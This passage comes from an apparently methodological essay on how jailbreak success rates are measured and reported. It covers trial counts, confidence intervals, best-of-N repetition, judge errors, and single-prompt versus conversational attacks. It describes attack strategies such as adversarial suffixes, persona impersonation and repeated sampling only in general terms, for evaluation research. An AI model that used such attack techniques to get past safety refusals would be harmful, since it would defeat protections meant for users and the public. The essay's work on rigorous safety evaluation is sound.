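GPT-5's result mattered to the most people because it was ChatGPT's main model at the time, but it rested on only 20 tests, far fewer than the 250 trials on the two open models. NBC News was suitably cautious, writing that GPT-5 "doesn't appear to be susceptible" to the jailbreak and giving the number of tests in the next sentence. If the jailbreak worked on 5% of attempts, 20 attempts in a row would still all fail 36% of the time. If 250 attempts had all failed, the upper limit on its success rate would have been 1.2%.

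Twenty trials were still enough to compare GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini. If attacks succeeded against GPT-5 about 49% of the time, as they did against GPT-5-mini, it would refuse 20 times in a row only about once in 700,000 such tests. This assumes that the reporters put similar questions to both models and that the attempts were independent. If they asked GPT-5 four questions five times each, the result would be much weaker evidence about other questions.

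According to the article, the difference between the models mattered in practice because ChatGPT switched free users from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours. Someone who read only that GPT-5 had refused every time could therefore have overestimated the safety of ChatGPT as a whole.

The four rival companies' models are the hardest to assess. NBC News reports that they all declined to answer questions about creating biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. If the reporters asked each model one question about each kind of weapon, three refusals would leave an upper limit of 63% on the rate at which it answers such questions. A hundred refusals out of a hundred would lower that limit to 3%. Readers can't tell which number of questions is closer to the truth, so the article gives them little basis for judging whether Claude or Gemini was safer than GPT-5.

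NBC News also overstates a rate in one sentence that it gives correctly elsewhere in the article. It writes that four OpenAI models, including GPT-5-mini, "consistently agreed to help with extremely dangerous requests", but by its own figures GPT-5-mini refused about half the time.

### Counts and intervals in research papers

Journalists can only report what researchers give them, and the number of successes is sometimes hard to find in research papers. A 2024 paper by Guan and others reported that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 both comply with fewer harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones. To check this claim, Beyer and colleagues compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the two public datasets in the paper. They had to estimate the counts by counting pixels in a figure.

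According to these estimates, o1 answered 232 of 250 prompts correctly on XSTest, a test of needless refusals, and Claude answered 222 correctly. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, the figures were 274 for o1 and 247 for Claude. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the public results do not establish the claim at the usual significance level. They still consider the claim sound because the paper also used larger internal datasets.

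Of the two public datasets, XSTest provides the weaker evidence. In a test that ignores the pairing of prompts, a gap as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 16% of the time on XSTest and less than 1% of the time on StrongREJECT. The internal data is therefore needed mainly for the claim about harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues add that automatic judges can make researchers too confident about safety, which is a reason to be careful with the StrongREJECT result as well.

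Beyer and colleagues write that safety papers rarely report uncertainty. They also discuss the opposing view that small datasets are enough to detect large effects. Cisco's comparison of R1 with o1 supports that view, since 50 requests per model were plenty to detect the difference. But researchers don't know in advance whether an effect will be large, and readers can't check whether it was large enough without knowing the number of requests.

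No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often safety papers or system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models) give counts or confidence intervals. *Audit Cards* (2025) comes fairly close. It examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. That suggests careless reporting in general, but a report that omits these details could still include every count.

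Papers differ widely in how they report jailbreak rates. *Automating Deception* (2025) calculates a 95% Wilson interval for every rate, but the full set is in an appendix, which a hurried journalist may not read. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) also uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates are close to 0% or 100%.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models with 250 trials each and gives an interval for every model. Of the 21 pairs of models, 14 differ significantly at the 5% level. The paper doesn't correct for testing so many pairs, but if all seven models were equally vulnerable, only about one pair would differ significantly by chance on average. Most of the 14 differences are probably real, though one that barely passed the threshold might not be. The other seven pairs showed no clear difference even with 250 trials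 per model, so ranking the models from first to seventh would be misleading.

Other researchers leave out intervals but limit their claims. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat their complete experiment and therefore report their success rates "without claiming statistical significance". *PACE* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, explains that its main tables give only the observed rates and that readers should treat differences between them as descriptive. It gives the count and a Wilson interval for one important result. It also reports technical failures such as timeouts separately, so readers can see how many trials had no valid outcome. Someone who copies a rate from one of the main tables into a news article or a slide will probably omit these explanations.

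Researchers can also be too optimistic about the precision of their tests. *GuidedBench* (2025) defends its use of 200 test cases with a simulation in which the 95% intervals were on average 6.2 percentage points wide. It argues that this is enough because different jailbreak methods usually differ by more than 10 points. But if each case either succeeds or fails, an interval from 200 independent trials is that narrow only when the rate is close to 5% or 95%. At a rate of 50%, it is about 14 points wide. With 200 cases per method and no pairing, researchers would detect a difference between true rates of 50% and 60% only about half the time.

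These papers show that reporting counts and intervals is practical, but they are not evidence that it is common, because a search for papers that discuss their statistics will find the more careful ones.

### Inferring readers' errors from missing counts

A missing count is no evidence that readers neglect sample size, because they never saw the number. It is only slightly better evidence that the writer neglects it. Writers may leave the count out because they think it doesn't matter, because they are short of space, or because they expect readers to follow a link. Willison gave the number of attempts for Anthropic's test but not for Rehberger's, in two short posts less than three weeks apart. A general insensitivity to sample size would not explain why only one post has the number.

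Some of the clearest mistakes in the coverage had little to do with sample size. Security Arsenal treated the results of two tests as contradictory even though the tests used different attacks, and it would have been just as wrong if Rehberger had run 500 trials. SecurityWeek confused requests with attempts, an error that displaying "50 of 50" more prominently would not have corrected.

It is more revealing when writers have the count and still draw a conclusion it can't support. Cisco's researchers knew that R1 and Llama 3.1 differed by only two requests, yet they wrote that R1 contrasted starkly with other leading models. But they may have been thinking mainly of o1, which they mentioned by name, or may have wanted a strong message for a company blog that also promoted Cisco's security products.

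Researchers could get better evidence by collecting several hundred articles about jailbreak tests whose counts are known. They could check whether writers use more cautious language for small studies than for large ones with similar rates. Equally confident language at 5 trials and at 500 would suggest that the writers were ignoring the count, especially if they had printed it themselves. Editors and press offices also influence the wording, so such a study could not replace an experiment with individual journalists.

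## What a larger number of trials does not settle

In their critique of jailbreak research, Chouldechova and colleagues are "primarily concerned with" validity, which is whether a figure measures what it is supposed to measure, and less with sampling variability. On this view, small samples are the lesser problem, because more trials do not correct a faulty measurement.

They set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the true rates behind the two figures be worth comparing. Two-year survival on a new drug should not be compared with three-year survival on an old one, for example, however many patients took part. Measurement validity requires that each study's procedure actually estimate the true rate. For instance, the requests have to be harmful, and the judge has to recognize a successful attack.

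### One answer or the best of 392

Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. One attack, GCG, adds a string of characters to the harmful request and adjusts the string over 500 steps. The researchers who published the comparison then collected one answer per request, and GCG succeeded on 31% of requests. Their own attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a program chose the most promising one for the judge. This attack succeeded on 89%.

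The researchers concluded that their attack was more effective, but it had 392 tries at each request. If each try has only a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one of the 392 answers will be harmful 98% of the time. Testing ten times as many requests would have made both attacks' success rates more precise without showing which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using the strings it produces as it runs.

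Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone can raise a success rate. An earlier study had given 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries per request and compared them with a baseline that sent each of 160 unaltered requests once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded on 31% of requests and the best jailbreak on 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the remaining five-point difference is hard to interpret, but much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

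Some of those 160 requests also fail the second condition, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Yet the earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category as a weakness of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With 1,000 such requests, the study would have measured precisely how often the models answer mostly acceptable questions.

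### From one attempt to a thousand

If an attack has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, or 63% when p is 1% and k is 100. The formula can convert a published rate for one attempt into a rate for many only if every request is equally difficult. With an average rate of 1%, 63% of requests will succeed within 100 attempts if each request has a 1% chance. If half of the requests have a 2% chance and the others have none, 43% will succeed. If one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, the share that succeeds stays at 1%.

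Real requests do differ this much. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attacks on several leading models with 159 requests. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all the requests falls much more slowly, because a small group with extremely low success rates keeps failing for thousands of attempts. Llama 3 8B was the exception because it had no such group, and every request eventually succeeded.

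Applying the formula to each request separately causes the opposite error. Suppose a request has a true success rate of 0.2%. It has an 82% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and a researcher who then enters the observed rate of 0% into the formula will predict that it never succeeds. In 1,000 attempts, it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER that avoids both errors. It assumes that the success rates of the individual requests follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. A curve with a small α puts many requests close to zero. The researchers attack each request n times, count its successes, and find the α and β that make the whole set of counts most likely.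 A request with no successes then counts as one whose rate is probably low, not as one that is impossible to break. For a large number of attempts N, the predicted rate is approximately

rate after N attempts = 1 − (1 − rate after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

If α is 0.3, for example, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. A rate of 60% after 100 attempts would become 80% after 1,000.

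Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests with three attacks, two models and two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for the formula applied to each request separately. Its worst error was six points. The fitted values are specific to one attack, model, judge and collection of requests, and would have to be estimated again if any of these changed.

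The same experiments show why anyone ranking attacks needs to report the number of attempts per request. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a program trained to write adversarial text did better on the first attempt than an attack that randomly changes letters. By the 15th attempt the random changes had overtaken it, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained program. Even a very large study of first attempts would therefore have ranked the two attacks wrongly for an attacker with 15 tries.

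### Single prompts and conversations

In *Proprietary Problems*, a report for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models with far more trials than most of the studies described so far. Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts. GPT-5.4 complied with 55 of them, or 2.74% (95% Wilson interval: 2.1% to 3.6%). They also attacked the models in conversations, where the attacker can rephrase a refused request, adopt a persona or build up to the request gradually. GPT-5.4's rate in these conversations was 24.68%.

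The number of independent trials behind this second rate is harder to determine because attacks within a conversation are probably related. The report covers 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. Even if GPT-5.4's results were only as informative as 97 independent trials, the interval would run from about 17% to 34%, far above the rate for single prompts.

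Both rates can be sound because they measure different things. The lower one matters to a company whose software sends the model isolated messages, and the higher one to a company that offers an open-ended chatbot. Testing more single prompts would only narrow the interval around the lower rate of 2.74%.

Readers also cannot convert between the success rate for single prompts and the rate for conversations. In Cisco's earlier tests of eight downloadable models, conversations succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. Among the 15 commercial models, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 18% for single prompts and 73% for conversations, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had rates of 34% and 8%. A buyer choosing between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite would pick a different model depending on which rate they read.

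These gaps can't be attributed entirely to the number of turns, because the two sets of attacks probably differ in other ways. One model's rate fell by 26 points, which would be hard to explain if the conversations had used the same requests and only given the attacker more chances. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that when one conversational attack beats another, the reason may be better prompts, a better strategy or a larger search budget. Cisco's team also chose its prompts partly because they tended to succeed, so neither rate estimates how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

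A study can also count success by jailbreak, rather than by answer or conversation. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks models by the estimated cost of finding one jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts to obtain these figures, but a reader still can't compare them with a success rate.

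### Errors by the judge

Even when two studies define success in the same way, their judges may make mistakes. If a judge recognizes a share T of the real successes and wrongly counts a share F of the failures as successes, the expected observed rate is

observed rate = T × true rate + F × (1 − true rate)

Running more trials does not correct a judge's errors. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human verdicts. The best one, JADES, wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes in one of two test sets. Suppose that a judge has this error rate and never misses a real success, and that the attack's true success rate is 10%. The expected observed rate is then 10% + 5.8% × 90%, or 15.2%, regardless of the number of trials.

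| Trials | Successes according to the judge | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | How often such an interval contains the true 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 16% | 8–29% | About 78% of the time |
| 500 | 76 | 15.2% | 12–19% | About 6% of the time |
| 5,000 | 761 | 15.2% | 14–16% | Practically never |

The bias is 5.2 points in every row. The smallest study's interval usually includes the true rate, but only because the interval is so wide. The largest study's interval almost always excludes the true rate, so a reader who correctly trusts large samples more than small ones will be most confident in the wrong figure.

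Judge error can also make two equally vulnerable models appear different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on both models have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But the judge is more likely to label one model's answers as successes, so the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%. With 50 attacks per model, the counts might be about 30 and 23, a difference chance could easily explain. With 500 per model, they would be about 300 and 230, a gap that chance alone would produce roughly once in 100,000 comparisons. The larger study would rule out chance, and the reader would wrongly conclude that one model is more vulnerable than the other.

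False positives accumulate over repeated attempts. If a model always refuses but the judge has an independent 1% chance of misreading each refusal as a success, about 63% of requests will appear to succeed within 100 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found signs of this with an attack that generates up to 10,000 answers per request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers allowed for flagged answers that people considered harmless. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. SABER does not solve this problem, because Feng and colleagues checked its predictions against the verdicts of automatic judges.

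Judges' error rates depend heavily on which answers they grade. In Mu's study, a widely used classifier called HarmBench agreed with people on 88% of the answers in one test set. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, its accuracy on answers to unaltered requests was as low as 45% for one model, below the 50% expected from guessing. The second test was much harder because people labeled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. Readers can't infer from either figure how the classifier would perform on a new attack.

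Researchers who know a judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to correct for them:

true rate = (observed rate − F) / (T − F)

In the worked example, this correction recovers the true rate of 10%, but F is itself estimated from a limited number of human verdicts. Mu's published percentages imply that JADES wrongly passed about 11 of 190 failed attacks, which gives a 95% Wilson interval for F of 3% to 10%. The precision of the corrected rate therefore still depends on sample size, in this case the number of answers that people checked.

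### Why a reader needs both checks

Chouldechova and colleagues are right that a confidence interval cannot fix a comparison between one answer and the best of 392, but a small sample can still be the larger problem. In the worked example, the judge shifts the rate by 5.2 points, while the typical error from chance is about 16 points with five trials, 5 points with 50 and 1.6 points with 500. The judge therefore becomes the larger source of error only above about 50 trials. A worse judge, or a difference in the number of tries, would lower that threshold.

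The two checks also protect against different mistakes. A reader of Rehberger's auto-mode results needed the number of trials to see that 80% was a very rough estimate, and a description of the attacks to see why it did not contradict an earlier 0%. GPT-5.4's 2.74% comes from 2,006 trials, so the count is not a concern, but a reader may see so many trials and assume that the figure describes the model's safety in general.

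Readers may find it easier to check the number of trials than the quality of the judge or the requests. The science journalists in Bottesini and colleagues' experiment placed more trust in studies with more participants, but whether those participants were representative seemed to matter little to them. If readers of jailbreak rates behave similarly, printing the number of trials more prominently could make them too confident in large studies with poor judges or unsuitable requests. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same report of 400 successes in 500 trials and telling only one group that the judge counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success.

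## Counts, intervals and warnings in words and tables

To get readers to notice that a jailbreak rate comes from only five trials, a writer can print the count, add a confidence interval or state that the study was small. Psychologists and health researchers have tested versions of all three, but many measured whether readers understood or trusted the text. Readers can understand and trust a text and still be as confident in a rate from 5 trials as in one from 500, so the most useful experiments vary the number of observations and measure how much readers' confidence changes.

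In *Plain language summaries*, Stoll, Kerwer and colleagues (2022) reviewed 90 articles on research summaries for lay readers, including 17 writing guidelines. They found no empirical evidence for most of the guidelines' rules, so style guides don't settle how to present jailbreak rates.

### The count beside the percentage

Obrecht, Chapman and Gelman (2007), in *Intuitive t tests*, asked 203 undergraduates how confident they were that one product in a pair was better than the other. The students saw each product's average rating, the number of raters and the standard deviation, which shows how much the raters disagreed. The researchers gave each of these a low and a high value, chosen so that moving from low to high changed the comparison's statistical power by the same amount for all three. The students gave most weight to the average, less to the number of raters and very little to the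 standard deviation.

Readers of jailbreak rates can ignore the standard deviation. When every trial ends in success or failure, the rate determines the standard deviation, so readers need only the rate and the number of trials.

Each student judged several pairs, and the number of raters varied between pairs, which may have drawn attention to it. Zhan and Savani (2022) removed this hint in the six experiments of *Relative insensitivity to sample sizes in judgments of frequency distributions* by showing different sample sizes to different people. The sizes differed by factors of 50, 100 and 400, but confidence rose only slightly with them. An average of 3,000 observations is ten times as precise as an average of 30, yet people are "similarly confident in the results from 30 versus 3,000 observations", according to the paper's subtitle.

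Someone who reads a news story about one jailbreak test is in a similar position to these participants, and may be only a little less confident after reading "4 of 5" than after reading "400 of 500". The journalists and jurors in the earlier experiments responded more strongly to sample size, but they each read several summaries. A writer could give readers a similar comparison by mentioning a second count, such as one from an earlier 500-trial test of the same attack, though these experiments did not test that.

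Obrecht (2019), in *Sample size weighting follows a curvilinear function*, explains some of the conflicting results by showing that people become less sensitive to sample size as samples grow. An increase from 5 to 50 trials affects their confidence more than an increase from 500 to 545. This is reasonable, but people apply much the same curve to tasks that need different ones. If one team reports 4 successes in 5 trials and another reports 20 in 50, the second study is only about three times as precise, but it should count ten times as much when a reader combines the two. The combined rate is 24 of 55, or 44%, whereas simply averaging 80% and 40% gives 60%. Obrecht found that people with better number skills use sample size more, but still too little.

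Writers can also list the individual results, which takes only a few words for a five-trial study: success, success, failure, success, success. Obrecht, Chapman and Gelman gave some students all the individual ratings as well as the summary, but those students did not use sample size more. Obrecht later found that individual results can help people with weaker number skills.

The one addition that Zhan and Savani found to reduce the error was the result of a statistical test, which showed how well the data fitted the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) compared with the alternative. Such a test accounts for sample size, so readers don't have to adjust for it themselves. For example, the null hypothesis might be that a jailbreak works exactly half the time, and the alternative that all true rates are equally likely. Four successes in five trials are only 1.07 times as likely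 under the alternative as under the null, which is practically no evidence either way. Forty successes in 50 trials are more than 2,000 times as likely.

A jailbreak study often has no obvious null hypothesis, and choosing a success rate of 50% is arbitrary. The success rate of an older jailbreak, or of the same requests without a jailbreak, may be a better choice. Writers should also do more than call a result "significant". In *The significance fallacy in inferential statistics*, people who read that a result was significant assumed that the effect was large, but the label made little difference to their guesses about the sample size.

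Reporting the size of the prompt collection could mislead readers, because they might judge the sample by its share of the collection, as participants did in Bar-Hillel's *The role of sample size in sample evaluation*.

### A range of plausible rates

A confidence interval shows directly how imprecise a rate is, but some writers leave it out because they fear readers will lose trust in the figure or its source.

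In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether telling people that a figure is uncertain reduces their trust in it. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly after the verbal statements.

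This is more reassuring for a statistics office with fairly precise figures than for a five-trial jailbreak study, whose figure readers should trust much less than one from 500 trials. The experiments measured perceived uncertainty and trust but did not vary the number of observations, so they can't show whether a range leads readers to give sample size the right weight.

Experts also misunderstand intervals. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology six false statements about what a 95% interval means. On average, both groups accepted more than three, and the researchers did hardly any better than the students.

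Some of these misunderstandings may do little harm in practice. For example, many people think that a particular 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate. After 4 successes in 5 trials, the Wilson interval is 38% to 96%. For a reader who initially considered all rates equally likely, the range that does have a 95% chance of containing the true rate is almost the same, at 36% to 96%, so a reader who makes this mistake will still be suitably unsure. Hoekstra and colleagues tested comprehension, and a reader could fail their test and still respond sensibly to a wide interval. To test whether readers do respond sensibly, researchers would have to show them intervals from small and large studies and measure their confidence in the rate.

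### A sentence about the size of the study

In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) tested a plain verbal warning in a randomized trial with 1,633 members of the German public. Participants imagined having tinnitus and read one of eight summaries of the evidence for an invented drug. All eight gave the same numerical results, but one also included the warning that the pros and cons could not be fully judged because "only a small number of people took part in the studies".

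The warning had little effect. Of those who read it, 31% considered the drug's benefit unclear, compared with 29% of those who read a similar summary without the warning. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 7 percentage points lower to 11 points higher, which is compatible with a modest effect but not a large one. The two groups were also about equally willing to take the drug.

They did rate the quality of the evidence slightly lower, at 2.89 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.14 among those who read only that more research was needed. The researchers suspect that the difference may reflect the wording of the rating scale.

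The participants also rated how certain they were of their judgment, and the warning did not lower those ratings. But the ratings are ambiguous, because a reader can be very certain that a drug's benefit is unclear. All the summaries described the same results, and the researchers did not vary the sample size between them, so the trial measured how readers react to a warning and not how they use sample size.

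Büchter and colleagues suggest that readers may need to know what a limitation means for them. They cite a trial of drug fact boxes, short tables of benefits and harms. In that trial, explaining what certain gaps in the evidence meant changed people's intention to take a drug by 12 percentage points in one case and 19 in the other. Those gaps concerned indirect measures of benefit and the unknown safety of new drugs, so the result may not apply to small samples. A similar explanation for a jailbreak would be that five attempts cannot show whether the attack usually works or usually fails.

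The position of the warning may also matter. Büchter and colleagues placed theirs after the claim that the drug may work. They suggest opening with it instead, because psychological research has found that a reason for doubt can weaken a message that follows it. A writer might equally well put the count last, so that readers remember it when they form a judgment. The trial did not compare positions, so it supports neither choice.

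An experiment on a related kind of statistic can't show whether people use a number more when it comes last, either. In *When Type 2 Processing Misfires*, Ferreira, Soro and colleagues (2022) gave 86 students problems about groups such as 996 women and 4 men. The students always saw these numbers before a description of one person, and could press a key to see the numbers again.

It does suggest that making numbers more prominent carries a risk. In some problems, the researchers had interviewed equal numbers of men and women, which made the 996 and the 4 irrelevant, but participants often used them anyway. Readers of a jailbreak report might rely on the 720 attempts when the relevant number is the 72 scenarios behind them.

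### Frequencies and icon arrays

Guides to communicating risk often recommend frequencies, such as "8 in 10", or icon arrays, which are grids of small figures with the affected ones colored differently. Both can help readers compare proportions, but that does not necessarily mean they help readers judge precision.

Garcia-Retamero, Galesic and Gigerenzer (2010), in *Do icon arrays help reduce denominator neglect?*, studied how people judge treatments tested on groups of unequal size. If 80 of 800 untreated patients die and 5 of 100 treated patients die, the treatment halves the risk, but someone who compares only the 80 and the 5 will think it prevents almost all deaths. In two studies, people often made this kind of mistake when they saw only numbers, and adding icon arrays made their estimates of the risk reduction more accurate.

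Someone who avoids this denominator neglect may still trust a study of 120 patients as much as this one of 900 if the death rates are the same.

Two later experiments have the same limitation. Colomé, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Tubau (2018), in *Too Worried to Judge*, gave 143 psychology students medical statistics either as written frequencies or as arrays of 100 icons. The students found the icons easier to understand. Those who saw icons also distinguished more clearly between risks of 20% and 33%, but their recommendations to a friend or relative did not differ from those of the other students. Every scenario described 100 people, so the experiment could not show whether sample size affected the students' judgments.

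In *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions* (Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues, 2025), 256 people judged whether a substance cured headaches. In the data they saw, 18 of the 24 patients who took it recovered, as did 6 of the 8 who didn't. Both rates are 75%, so the researchers treated zero as the correct rating on an effectiveness scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 54 with a table of numbers, 45 with a table of icons and 40 with a frequency tree, a diagram that splits the total into smaller and smaller groups.

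The icons and the tree helped people see that the two rates were equal. But with only eight untreated patients, the 95% interval for the difference in recovery runs from 27 percentage points worse with the substance to 36 points better. The trial was too small to show whether the substance worked, and the experiment did not test whether readers would recognize this.

Frequencies can even hide a small sample. Büchter and colleagues warn that readers of their summaries may have mistaken simple frequencies for the number of people studied. Rewriting 4 successes in 5 trials as "80 out of 100 attacks succeed" invites the same mistake. A study with 80 successes in 100 trials would have a 95% interval of 71% to 87%, far narrower than the 38% to 96% for 4 in 5. An array of 100 icons would be equally misleading. The safest frequency to report is the original count, and an icon array for this study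 should have only five icons.

### Cisco's labels and its three-point threshold

Conley and Chang's 2026 report for Cisco combines several of these formats. For each of the 15 models, it prints the attack success rate and the half-width of its 95% interval (the distance from the middle to either end). By the report's formula, GPT-5.4's rate for single prompts is 2.74% with a half-width of 0.71 points, and Claude Opus 4.5's is 2.19% with a half-width of 0.64. Two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least 0.55 points, as these do, about 31% of the time. The half-widths should therefore discourage readers from ranking the two, which is the report's stated reason for including them.

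The report also distinguishes "high-support" results, which come from many attacks, from "low-support" ones. One grid shows how each model responded to conversations on particular harmful subjects, and most cells contain five attacks. According to the caption, the percentages move in steps of 20 percentage points and are not precise estimates. If two of five attacks succeed, for example, the cell shows 40%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 12% to 77%.

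To make comparisons more reliable, the report pools the 15 models and gives the number of attacks, such as 75 for murder (61.33% successful) and 54 for bomb threats (3.70%). It excludes one family of attack strategies from its comparison because each model faced too few of those attacks. An appendix advises readers to treat any cell based on few attacks as a "hypothesis generator" and test it again with more.

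This advice is more useful than just noting that a sample is small, because readers learn what to do with the number. But Conley and Chang did not test how readers respond to it. Büchter and colleagues describe a study of medical summaries in which readers ignored or simplified labels that graded evidence quality on four levels. Security specialists may give Cisco's labels more attention than patients gave the medical ones.

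The report also proposes that developers test each new release on the three attack procedures with the highest success rates, such as impersonation and light paraphrasing, and on the three riskiest types of content. If the success rate for any of them rises by more than three percentage points from the previous release, the developer could hold the new model for review. Conley and Chang chose three points because the largest half-width for single prompts was 2.11 points, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

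That half-width applies to a model's rate over all 2,006 prompts. For a change between two releases, chance affects both rates, so the margin is √2 times as large, or 2.98 points. A three-point change on the full set therefore barely exceeds the margin.

But the rule applies to subsets of the prompts. The report ranks its top ten procedures and mentions others ranked lower, so there are at least 11. If each prompt uses one procedure, the average procedure has at most about 180 prompts per model, and some may have far fewer. The pooled rate of 37.50% for the most successful procedure, Imposter AI, could come from as few as eight prompts per model (45 successes in 120 attempts), though larger numbers would also fit.

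The table gives the margins of error for a success rate of 30%, which is close to the rates of the top procedures.

| Prompts per release | Half-width for one rate | Margin for a change between two releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2,006 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 200 | 6.4 points | 9.0 points |
| 50 | 12.7 points | 18.0 points |

With 200 prompts for each of three procedures and no real change in the model, results for at least one procedure would seem to get worse by more than three points about 56% of the time. Using the same prompts for both releases would reduce these false alarms, but at least one would still occur about 40% of the time if the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.5. The three types of content would add more false alarms.

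A false alarm under this rule only leads to a review, which may be acceptable if the rule also catches real problems. But reviewers may stop taking alarms seriously if every other release triggers a false one. To distinguish a three-point rise from chance, a developer would need about 1,800 prompts per procedure for each release, so a set of 2,006 would be too small for three procedures. The developer could instead calculate a separate threshold from each subset's count, or repeat the test with new prompts before holding a release.

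### Rewriting "the attack works 80% of the time"

The table shows rewritten versions of this sentence for a study with four successes in five trials. The last column covers only whether each version helps readers take account of sample size.

| Format | Rewritten sentence | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage alone | The attack succeeded in 80% of attempts. | None. Readers cannot use a count they don't have. |
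| Count | The attack succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts (80%). | Weak. Zhan and Savani found only slight sensitivity among people who saw one sample size. |
| Interval | The attack succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts (80%, 95% confidence interval 38% to 96%). | Indirect. Ranges make people notice uncertainty, but the experiments did not measure use of sample size. |
| Short warning | The attack succeeded in 80% of attempts, but the study was small. | Little. Büchter and colleagues found almost no effect on readers' conclusions. |
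| Explained warning | The attack succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts, too few to show whether it usually works or fails more often than not. | Indirect, from explanations of other gaps in medical evidence. |
| Test result | The attack succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts. An attack that works half the time would do at least as well in about one such test in five. | The best available. Zhan and Savani reduced insensitivity to sample size with a test result, though not with this wording. |
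| Frequency out of 100 | The attack succeeds 80 times out of 100. | None, and readers may think that there were 100 trials. |

Writers can combine some of these versions. The count takes up almost no space, and readers who know some statistics can calculate an interval from it. With room for a second sentence, writers could add the test result or the explained warning for other readers.

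## Graphs and simulated repeat samples

A written interval gives readers only the two ends of a range. A graph can also show how likely the rates in between are, or which other results the same test could have produced.

### Reading error bars

An error bar is a line that extends to either side of a plotted average or rate. If error bars show 95% Wilson intervals, the bar for 4 successful jailbreaks in 5 trials is about eight times as long as the bar for 400 in 500. Readers who know what the bars mean can see which rate is more precise without thinking about the number of trials.

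Error bars that look the same can mean different things. In *Error bars in experimental biology*, Cumming, Fidler and Vaux distinguish descriptive bars, which show how much individual observations differ, from inferential bars, which show how precisely researchers have estimated an average. Larger samples make only the inferential kind narrower. After 40 successes in 50 trials, a bar of one standard error extends about 6 percentage points to either side of 80%. A bar of one standard deviation extends 40 points, up to an impossible 120%, and would be just as long after 5,000 trials at the same success rate. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) cite a review of articles that appeared in *Nature Methods* in 2012. The error bars showed standard errors in 49% of cases and standard deviations in 42%, and in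 5% the article did not explain them. Only one case was a 95% confidence interval.

Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, tested people who publish such graphs. They invited researchers who had published articles in psychology, behavioral neuroscience and medicine to a website that showed two averages with error bars. Participants adjusted the figure until they thought the difference was only just significant at the 5% level. The 473 responses suggested that many leading researchers had "severe misconceptions" about how error bars relate to significance. Many also did not properly distinguish confidence intervals from standard errors.

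A difference can be significant even if two 95% intervals overlap, though readers commonly assume otherwise. Suppose that 400 of 500 attacks succeed against one model and 370 of 500 against another. The intervals are 76% to 83% and 70% to 78%, so they overlap slightly, but equally vulnerable models would differ this much only about 3% of the time. Standard-error bars, which are shorter, can be separate even when the difference is not significant. If 40 of 50 attacks succeed against one model and 33 of 50 against another, the bars do not overlap, but equally vulnerable models would differ this much about 18% of the time.

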